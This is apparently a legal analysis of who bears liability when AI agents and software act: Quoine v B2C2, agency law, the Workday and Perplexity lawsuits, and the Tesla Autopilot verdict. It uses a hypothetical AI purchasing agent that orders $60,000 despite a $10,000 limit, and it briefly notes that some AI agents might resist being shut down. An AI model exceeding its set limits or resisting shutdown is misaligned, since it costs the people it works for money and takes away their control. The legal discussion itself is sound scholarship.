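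Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. Since no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

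The majority examined what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also a director of B2C2, knew when he wrote the program. It asked whether he knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. Anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades would also have counted. But Boonen had added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had no idea that Quoine's system was failing. The majority applied this test only on the assumption that there was a relevant mistake, because it thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

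Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's own reaction was good evidence of this, since he emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

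### Whose knowledge counts for an AI agent

The majority's test depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Daley (2019) quotes the trial judge as saying that such programs "have no mind of their own." A person chose the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why he chose it.

The model developer, the agent builder and the deployer all shape what an AI agent does, but the agent may propose a price that none of them considered, and a different one if it runs again. In that case, a court that looked for the programmer's reasons for the price would find none. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have minds of their own, and the Singapore Court of Appeal did not have to decide how.

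A further problem arises when a deployer buys its AI agent from an outside company. The court could easily treat Boonen's knowledge as B2C2's because he was its director. If B2C2 had rented an AI agent instead, its right to keep the bitcoin might depend on what engineers at another company had foreseen, even if they had never heard of Quoine. The majority also referred to the person running the algorithm, which is a better approach because it lets a court examine what the deployer knew. Lord Mance's test is easier still to apply because it works the same way whether a person, a deterministic program or an AI agent set the price.

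On either approach, a court considers the programmer's state of mind when deciding whether the contract stands, but this does not make the programmer a party to it. Nobody suggested that Boonen personally had sold the ether, and an outside developer would not become the seller just because its engineers had foreseen the mistake.

### Authority and instruments

Under agency law, a legal agent must first consent to act for the principal, as *AI Agents are not ready* notes. The legal agent can then bind the principal through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants it to do, including steps incidental to the task. Apparent authority, which English lawyers often call ostensible authority, covers what the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized to do.

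Suppose a shop owner privately tells her manager never to order more than $10,000 of stock. A supplier who knows him as the manager but doesn't know about the limit receives an order from him for $15,000. The manager had no actual authority to place it, but he probably had apparent authority, so the owner must pay. The supplier's belief that he had authority must come from something the owner said or did, such as giving him the job, and not just from the manager's own claim.

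An AI agent doesn't fit this scheme because it is not a person and cannot consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* instead treats it as a tool, in a comment that Kolt quotes: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, an order from an AI agent is the deployer's own order. The comment's reference to the people who *use* programs points to the deployer, not the developer.

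The words "at present" allow for change, and Kolt notes that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Some scholars think agency law would suit AI agents well, since it already deals with intelligent helpers who depart from their instructions. Others think it would only complicate matters. A possible compromise is to treat the case for applying agency law as stronger the more autonomous the software is.

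American statutes settle the narrower question of whether software can form a contract. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, both refer to "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Despite the name, they are not legal agents. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. Under E-SIGN, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

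So a deployer can't avoid a contract merely because software made it. But neither statute clearly settles what happens when the software exceeds its instructions. Under UETA's official comments, the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results, but this is based on software that stays within its preset programming. The comments add that AI might produce programs that act autonomously, and that courts may then interpret the statute accordingly.

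### The $60,000 order

Suppose a hotel licenses an AI purchasing agent from its builder, and the hotel's manager sets a limit of $10,000 per order. The agent finds a bulk discount on bed linen and orders $60,000 worth. The supplier's software accepts the order within seconds, and the hotel refuses to pay.

| Theory | Does the contract bind the hotel? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent is an instrument | Yes, almost certainly | The order is the hotel's own, and the supplier did not know of the limit |
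| E-SIGN and UETA | Probably | Automation is no defence, but the supplier must show that the order is attributable to the hotel |
| Actual authority, by analogy | No | The limit ruled out the order |
| Apparent authority, by analogy | Yes, if the hotel had made such an order look normal | Paying for earlier $50,000 orders from the same account would do this, while a history of $3,000 orders might not |
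| Unilateral mistake | No, if the supplier knew that the order was a mistake | A party cannot knowingly take advantage of another's mistake about a fundamental term |

*Quoine* leaves some room for argument here. The majority thought the traders had accepted whatever their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". An order for six times the limit is outside those parameters if the limit was a setting in the software. If the manager had only typed "try to spend about $10,000" as part of a longer request, it is less clear that the order exceeded any parameter.

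The theory that treats the AI agent as a mere tool is the worst for the hotel. If the AI agent counted as a legal agent, the hotel could argue that the AI agent had exceeded its authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, sees this as a weakness of agency law, because it stops binding the principal at the point where an autonomous system acts outside its user's direction. If the hotel weren't bound, the loss would fall on the supplier rather than the developer, because the supplier would have no buyer and would have to take back the linen. A human who placed an unauthorised order would normally owe the supplier compensation, because she implicitly promised that she had authority, but an AI agent has no money to pay it.

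The agent builder is not the buyer under any of these theories. If the contract binds the hotel, the hotel can only try to recover its loss from the builder. Suppose it keeps the $10,000 of linen it needed and resells the other $50,000 worth for $35,000, losing $15,000. It has a good contract claim if the builder promised a cap that would block larger orders and the cap failed, unless a disclaimer in the builder's terms bars the claim. The claim is weak if the builder offered such a cap and the manager left it off. A negligence claim would be harder to win, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses that the parties could have dealt with in their contract.

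The answer would be different if the hotel had hired a purchasing company to buy its linen and that company had used the same AI agent. The purchasing company would be the hotel's legal agent, and it would owe the hotel compensation for breaking its instructions by spending $60,000. The AI agent is equally autonomous in both cases. The result changes because the purchasing company agreed to do the buying, whereas the builder agreed only to supply software.

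### Why discretion does not free the principal

The $60,000 order exceeded the manager's limit. Suppose instead that the manager had set no limit and had asked the AI agent to keep the hotel stocked with linen at a good price. A human buyer with that instruction would have actual authority to place the bulk order if the order reflected a reasonable reading of what the hotel wanted. Choosing the supplier and the quantity was the buyer's job, so the hotel could not use the fact that the buyer had made those choices as a reason not to pay.

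Agency law exists because people hand over choices they can't or don't want to make themselves. Kolt gives the example of a user who hands an AI agent $100,000 and asks it to earn $1 million within months through online retail. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the kinds of deals or the customers to approach. A human would have to fill the same gaps, and the Restatement requires a legal agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Riedl and Desai (2025) find in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists and lawyers both recognise this problem of incomplete instructions.

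Principals may even leave the gaps on purpose. Kolt cites Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, for the point that a principal may expect a better-trained legal agent to know best what to do when the time comes. A company that switches on an AI agent's autonomous mode has much the same reason to leave gaps. According to Paula Dalley, whom Kolt also cites, the basic principle of agency law is that a principal who chooses to do business through a legal agent must bear the foreseeable consequences.

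In contract, then, responsibility follows the authority that a deployer gave or appeared to give, and not its control over each choice. An AI agent's autonomy can make it harder to say what the deployer authorised, but using discretion within that authority does not release the deployer. (Liability for wrongs, as opposed to contracts, has its own rules.)

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

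Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents but does not argue that it applies to them directly. He finds that AI agents raise the familiar problems of agency relationships. A principal may not know what its legal agent is doing or may give it unclear instructions, and the legal agent may be disloyal or pass the work to someone else. The usual remedies work much less well for AI agents, because they depend on paying, watching and punishing people.

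A commission motivates a human buyer because she wants money. An AI agent does not need money, and designing one to pursue it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also have nothing to do with motivation. A bonus would not stop an AI agent from misreading an unfamiliar price list, for example, because that is a failure of competence.

AI agents are difficult to monitor because they can work faster, and on a larger scale, than people can follow. Having humans check every step also defeats much of the purpose of a system meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may have the same faults. Fines, prison and disgrace may not deter software. A deployer can shut an AI agent down, but Kolt points out that this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and that some AI agents might resist.

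Loyalty raises a different problem, because the company that built the AI agent has its own commercial interests. Suppose the linen supplier secretly pays the builder a commission on every order. A human buyer who took such a payment would breach her duty of loyalty to the hotel. But the builder is not the hotel's legal agent, so it owes the hotel no such duty unless their contract creates one. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Christina Lee calls developers in this position "shadow principals", because they have a lasting but hidden influence over AI agents that agency law does not recognise. She would adapt duties such as loyalty to account for them. That seems better than making the builder liable for the whole purchase, since it addresses what the builder did wrong.

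These differences give the supplier no reason to seek its $60,000 from the builder, because the supplier never saw how the hotel paid or supervised its human buyers either. The differences matter more between the hotel and the builder, because the hotel has lost the ordinary ways of correcting a bad buyer, while the builder can still change the product. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, taking into account who had the safety-test results and who could alter the design. If liability depends on who could have prevented the harm, the builder should bear the hotel's $15,000 loss if the builder's spending cap failed, and the hotel should bear it if the manager never switched the cap on.

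## Workday and Perplexity: developers sued for what their software did for customers

The linen supplier could not hold the builder of the hotel's purchasing agent responsible, because the builder had agreed only to supply software, not to do the buying. Two pending American lawsuits test how far that defence extends. Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, and Amazon is suing Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. Both developers argue that their customers, not they, took the actions at issue. In 2024 a federal judge rejected that argument as a reason to dismiss the case against Workday. In August 2026 an appeals court accepted Perplexity's argument, but only for the purposes of computer-hacking law.

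### A hundred applications and no job

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. By his account, he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that screened applicants through Workday, and got none of them. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection by 1:50.

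Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleged that its software screened people out by race, age and disability because it relied on biased training data and on personality tests that people with depression tend to do worse on. American law forbids both intentional discrimination and practices with a "disparate impact", which disproportionately exclude a protected group even if nobody meant them to.

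Workday replied that the federal statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin relied on those words in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an employer's legal agent when the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants and deciding who gets an interview is such a function. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday, and the rejections in the middle of the night supported his case because they suggested that no human had made the decision.

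At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Workday discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because being aware of a biased result is not the same as intending it. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

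The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, had also argued that Workday was its customers' legal agent. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the EEOC's test is whether the employer has given the vendor "significant authority" to act on its behalf. An employer may do this by relying on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers.

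### The spreadsheet and the screener

Most software companies would not be liable under this theory. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts people by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's legal agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections, because their products take no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, takes part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

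No US court has come closer to making a developer's liability depend on what its software decides. But another of Judge Lin's examples suggests that the test is who supplied the discriminatory rule, which is slightly different from how autonomous the software is. In *Spirt*, a 1982 case, an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments, and the court held it liable as the employer's legal agent. Judge Lin wrote that, on Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations, a result she thought would be startling. That system would have had no autonomy, since it would only have applied a formula. It differs from the spreadsheet because the administrator supplied the discriminatory rule, whereas the employer in the spreadsheet example supplied its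 own.

Liability therefore seems to depend mainly on whose criteria the software applies. Autonomy still matters, because an employer that asks only for "good candidates" leaves nearly all the criteria to the software and its developer. But a developer could be liable for a simple program with a bad rule built in, and might not be liable for a sophisticated one that faithfully applied an employer's bad rule.

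The customer's lack of control played a part in the ruling. Workday relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable for discrimination. One reason was that employers control their supervisors closely and will correct them once the employers have to pay for the discrimination. Judge Lin replied that nobody had alleged such tight control over Workday or its tools, so making Workday liable would not merely duplicate the employer's liability. The autonomy argument therefore supported holding the developer liable in addition to the customer, not in its place.

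It also fits awkwardly with ordinary agency law, where a customer's lack of control over Workday should make Workday less like a legal agent. Judge Lin could largely avoid this difficulty because she was interpreting discrimination statutes, which courts read broadly to achieve their purpose. Her order is therefore much weaker authority outside discrimination law. The hotel's linen supplier, for example, could not use it to establish that the purchasing agent's builder was the hotel's legal agent.

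### Why the employers stay liable

Judge Lin began from the rule that an employer cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. If Workday's software has an unlawful disparate impact, an employer that used it to reject people is exposed to the same claim, even if the software chose the criteria. Connecticut has gone further, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), with a state law in effect since October 2026 that expressly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

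An employer might escape a claim of intentional discrimination if it didn't know how its vendor's tool was designed. At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin reasoned that nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor was. But the employer in her example avoids that claim because it didn't know about the design, and the same would be true if the tool were a crude keyword filter. The employer could still face a disparate-impact claim, which doesn't require intent.

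If the case arose in the United States, the builder of the recruiting agent that found candidates for a warehouse manager's job would face a greater risk of liability for discrimination than Workday. Its product chooses the five names that the employer sees, which is at least as much of a hiring function as the one Mobley describes. The product also searches for candidates, the element missing from Mobley's employment-agency claim. The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes to "procure employees for an employer". A builder that sells candidate searches might fit this definition directly, and then nobody would need to show that it was the employer's legal agent.

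### Fifteen thousand more applicants

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The plaintiffs could then notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 Workday lost another attempt to have claims dismissed, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The lawsuit now includes claims under California employment law as well as federal law.

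On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. It called itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. The dispute is over three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third shows recruiters past applicants. Workday says two companies built them using different training data, each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. A hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

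The point about switching features on resembles the Spanish data protection regulator's view that autonomy is the deployer's choice. It doesn't help Workday much here, because an employer delegates the screening by switching on a screening feature. The point about configuration is stronger, because an employer that wrote its own criteria into the software would be closer to the employer with the spreadsheet. The answer could therefore vary from job to job. The human recruiters matter less than Workday suggests, at least in principle, because Judge Lin treated recommending candidates as part of the hiring function. In practice, they make the case harder to prove. For example, if the software ranked a candidate 300th and the recruiter stopped reading at 50, both contributed to the rejection.

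Workday also says there is no evidence that its features ever scored most of the 15,000. It points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison alone is weak evidence about bias, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and the issue is whether this happened to older applicants more often where the software was on. But it is a serious problem for the claim that Workday rejected these particular people. A developer can be liable for performing a delegated function only if someone delegated it, and an employer that never enabled a feature did not delegate that function to Workday.

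If Workday wins in March, the legal-agent theory will survive, but each applicant may have to prove separately that the software screened them, which few people would do over one rejection.

### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon. Perplexity both develops and operates the service, and its customer is an ordinary shopper rather than a business deploying an AI agent.

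Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that the Assistant put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not giving customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

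Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, and its Californian equivalent. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Breaking it is a crime, and a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Perplexity's users had let the Assistant into their own accounts, but she held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with the members' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Chesney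 ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained.

The order never came into force because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 16 March, the day before it was due to take effect (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

### "The user accessed Amazon"

Perplexity argued on appeal that it had not accessed Amazon's computers because its own machines never entered Amazon's systems. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity's reasoning was that Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser, the Assistant analysed them there, and screenshots then went separately to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill feature, which enters a saved address or card number for the user without making the browser's developer the shopper. Amazon replied that autofill does not receive instructions from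 a company's servers on how to navigate a shop.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed with Perplexity and vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court said that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". The court still had to decide whether Perplexity had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. It decided that Perplexity had not, because access means entering a computer system, and the user's computer communicated with Amazon while Perplexity's servers did not. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The court found the Californian claim unlikely to succeed for similar reasons.

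The judges also worried that if the Assistant's visits were unauthorised access by Perplexity, the users who helped it gain access might be criminals too. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, American courts resolve the doubt against liability, and the court did so here.

The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. It found that Perplexity itself had not accessed Amazon's systems, so it did not have to decide whether the access was authorised. Judge Chesney's order no longer stands, but the appeals court did not reject her view that a user's permission is not enough. A company whose own servers entered Amazon's systems would still have to address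 the precedent in *Power Ventures*.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint uses evidence from Perplexity's own servers to accuse the company of misleading the appeals court, and that it now relies more on contract law. If Amazon can prove that those servers communicated with its own, that would undermine the main distinction between this case and *Power Ventures*.

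### A delegated function and a company's own acts

Both courts looked for a company or person behind the software, and neither treated the software itself as responsible for anything. They seem to disagree about software because Judge Lin refused to distinguish it from human decision-makers, while the Ninth Circuit gave great weight to the Assistant's being a tool. But the courts were applying statutes that define the wrong differently.

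Discrimination law covers an employer's legal agents, so Workday could be sued over the work its customers had delegated to it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, has no such provision, so Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. Judge Chesney thought it had, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Shoppers also delegated work to Perplexity, perhaps as much as Workday's customers delegated to Workday, but this made no difference under the CFAA.

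The Assistant's autonomy also made surprisingly little difference. A user who asks for coffee filters does not choose each click, and Perplexity's servers send the instructions for the clicks. The court focused on whose computer contacted Amazon. Perplexity would have been in a weak position if responsibility had depended on who chose the clicks. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's computer to its own data centre and changed nothing else, the Assistant would be just as autonomous and make the same purchases, but Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon, and the company would lose its best argument.

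Lawyers who have read the decision expect autonomy to matter more in later cases. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court left room for a different result if an AI agent had greater autonomy, or if its developer had greater control over it. Autonomy and developer control are different, although they can occur together. An AI agent that needs less direction from its user may depend more on its developer's servers, or it may run for hours without instructions from anyone. Only greater dependence on the developer's servers gives a court a reason to say that the developer, rather than the user, is accessing the website.

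### If the developer only supplied a download

Under Judge Lin's reasoning, a developer that sells a CV-screening program faces possible liability whether the program runs online or entirely on the employer's computers. She focused on the function that the employer delegates, not on how or where the work happens, and her remark about *Spirt* addressed a company that sells a discriminatory system instead of operating it. The EEOC's wording is less clear, because it refers to a procedure that the vendor *administers*, and an employer that installs a program on its own computers arguably administers it alone.

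Another court could also limit the order to online services. Workday sells subscriptions and runs the platform on which people apply, so the court did not need the remark about *Spirt* to reach its decision. A developer that sells a program and has no further involvement with it does not much resemble someone acting on the buyer's behalf. Still, if that developer chose the criteria and sold the program for rejecting applicants, Judge Lin's reasons for holding a developer liable apply almost as strongly, since the rejected applicants are no better off when the program runs on the employer's machine.

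The developer of a general-purpose model has a much stronger defence. If an employer downloads a model and writes its own instructions for ranking CVs, it has not delegated hiring to the model's developer. The developer's role is closer to that of a spreadsheet supplier, even though a model's output involves far more judgement than a spreadsheet's. If an agent builder had turned the same model into a screening product, that company would be the more likely defendant.

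A developer whose software is downloaded and runs on the user's machine, without guidance from the developer's servers, would probably not be liable under the CFAA. Perplexity won although its servers guided the Assistant through Amazon's site, so this developer should win more easily. Even Judge Chesney's reasoning would be hard to apply here, because she relied partly on the transfer of private data to Perplexity's servers.

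Other kinds of claim might still succeed. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG over software for buying up event tickets. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, RMG gave the software to ticket brokers, who ran it themselves, and then kept helping them, for instance by passing their purchase requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the August ruling means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on some other theory. Because RMG kept helping the brokers, the case is an imperfect precedent for a developer that only provides software to download. But it does suggest that a developer cannot avoid liability merely by having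 customers download the software if it keeps helping them get past a website's defences.

A website that cannot hold the developer liable can turn to the users. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service with users. Suing its own customers would be bad for business, and when Amazon can recognise an AI agent, blocking it is easier. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, and people who had sent Muse to shop for them saw a notice that its visits broke the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

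## Tesla's Autopilot: product defects and how juries divide fault

Perplexity argued that its users, not the company, had entered Amazon's shop. After a Tesla ran a stop sign with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on and killed a woman, Tesla similarly argued that the driver, not the company, had caused the crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, but Tesla still owes about $243 million unless an appeals court intervenes. Autopilot is not an AI agent, since it only steers and controls the car's speed. But with many AI agents, too, software does most of a job and a person has to watch it.

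### What makes a product defective

American product liability is mostly state law. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for software, because every copy is the same, so disputes are mostly about design and warnings. Florida has two tests for a defective design, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in the Tesla case. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the safest possible design.

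Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to prepare repeat prescriptions, and the agent doubles a patient's dose and injures her. She could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have required a pharmacist to approve any change of dose. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects plaintiffs to argue this way, pointing to weak guardrails or the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions. She would then be alleging that the agent's autonomy is the defect, which is a more direct argument for the developer's liability than claiming that the pharmacy had lost control.

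Under Florida law, an injured plaintiff would have to judge the design by the state of the art when the product was made, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. For software that changes every few weeks, she would first need to establish which version hurt her.

A maker must also warn of dangers that are neither obvious nor already known to the user. In Florida, the warning must describe the harm that may follow, and a claim succeeds only if the inadequate warning caused the injury. Someone who never read a warning usually can't sue over its wording, unless the maker's own failings kept them from reading it. The injured person doesn't have to be the user, so the patient could sue the builder for failing to warn the pharmacy.

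A separate rule protects companies that supply only a part. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration created the defect. A model developer that sold the builder ordinary access to a general-purpose model would have a good defence against the patient's claim. That defence would be much weaker if the developer's engineers had helped design the prescription workflow.

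Product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to other property, not purely financial loss, so it could do little for the hotel whose purchasing agent bought too much linen.

### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. Whether that includes AI software is unsettled in the United States. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive says that software is a product.)

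The best-known American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

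The exception for ideas and expression might help an AI agent's builder less than it would help a chatbot company, because an action such as doubling a dose is hard to describe as the expression of an idea.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The court in the Tesla case cited the ruling five weeks after it came out, but only for the point that a person who already knows a product's risks can't blame a missing warning. Other plaintiffs have still taken up the theory. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz mentions a suit by Florida's attorney general alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards. Tesla could hardly argue that its software was not a product, because the software came inside a car.

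### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on a dark two-lane road. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62, but Autopilot's steering stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, showing only a message on the display. The Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

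McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that stopping at signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid collisions if he failed to.

In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. It had already locked him out once on the final trip, and he was one warning away from another lockout when he crashed. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

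### The alleged defects

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that it should have prevented Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already enforced such limits. They also argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers' attention better, and that a car able to detect a parked vehicle should have braked or sounded an alarm.

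Tesla replied that industry guidance let drivers decide when to use such a system, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in time with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars brake for hazards that aren't there, and other cars might then hit them from behind. This is a good answer to the braking theory but a weaker one to the theory about roads, because Tesla had already decided where drivers should not use the steering function and only had to make the software enforce that limit.

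Causation was the harder issue for the plaintiffs. Their experts conceded that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, and that he would probably have watched the road if he had trusted it less. Judge Beth Bloom thought a jury could believe this. She wrote that an injury may have more than one legal cause, and that a defect need not be the main one.

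On warnings, Tesla said everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom asked instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. She was not convinced that they did, given the product's name and Elon Musk's claims that it was safer than human drivers. Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself. The messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so she classed them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned death, but drivers had to find the manual on the touchscreen.

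### From 33 per cent to $243 million

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, attributes $59 million of this to Benavides's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's 33 per cent share is $42.57 million. McGee's share is the remaining $86.43 million, but he won't pay it under this judgment because he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

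The same percentages would have produced very different payments under other rules, or if the injured person had been the driver. The table assumes a loss of $129 million throughout and leaves out punitive damages.

| Who sues | Rule | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Several liability, as in this case | $42.57 million |
| Bystanders | Joint and several liability | Up to $129 million, probably less a credit for McGee's settlement |
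| Bystanders | Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault | $42.57 million |
| A driver 67 per cent at fault | Comparative fault with no cut-off | $42.57 million |
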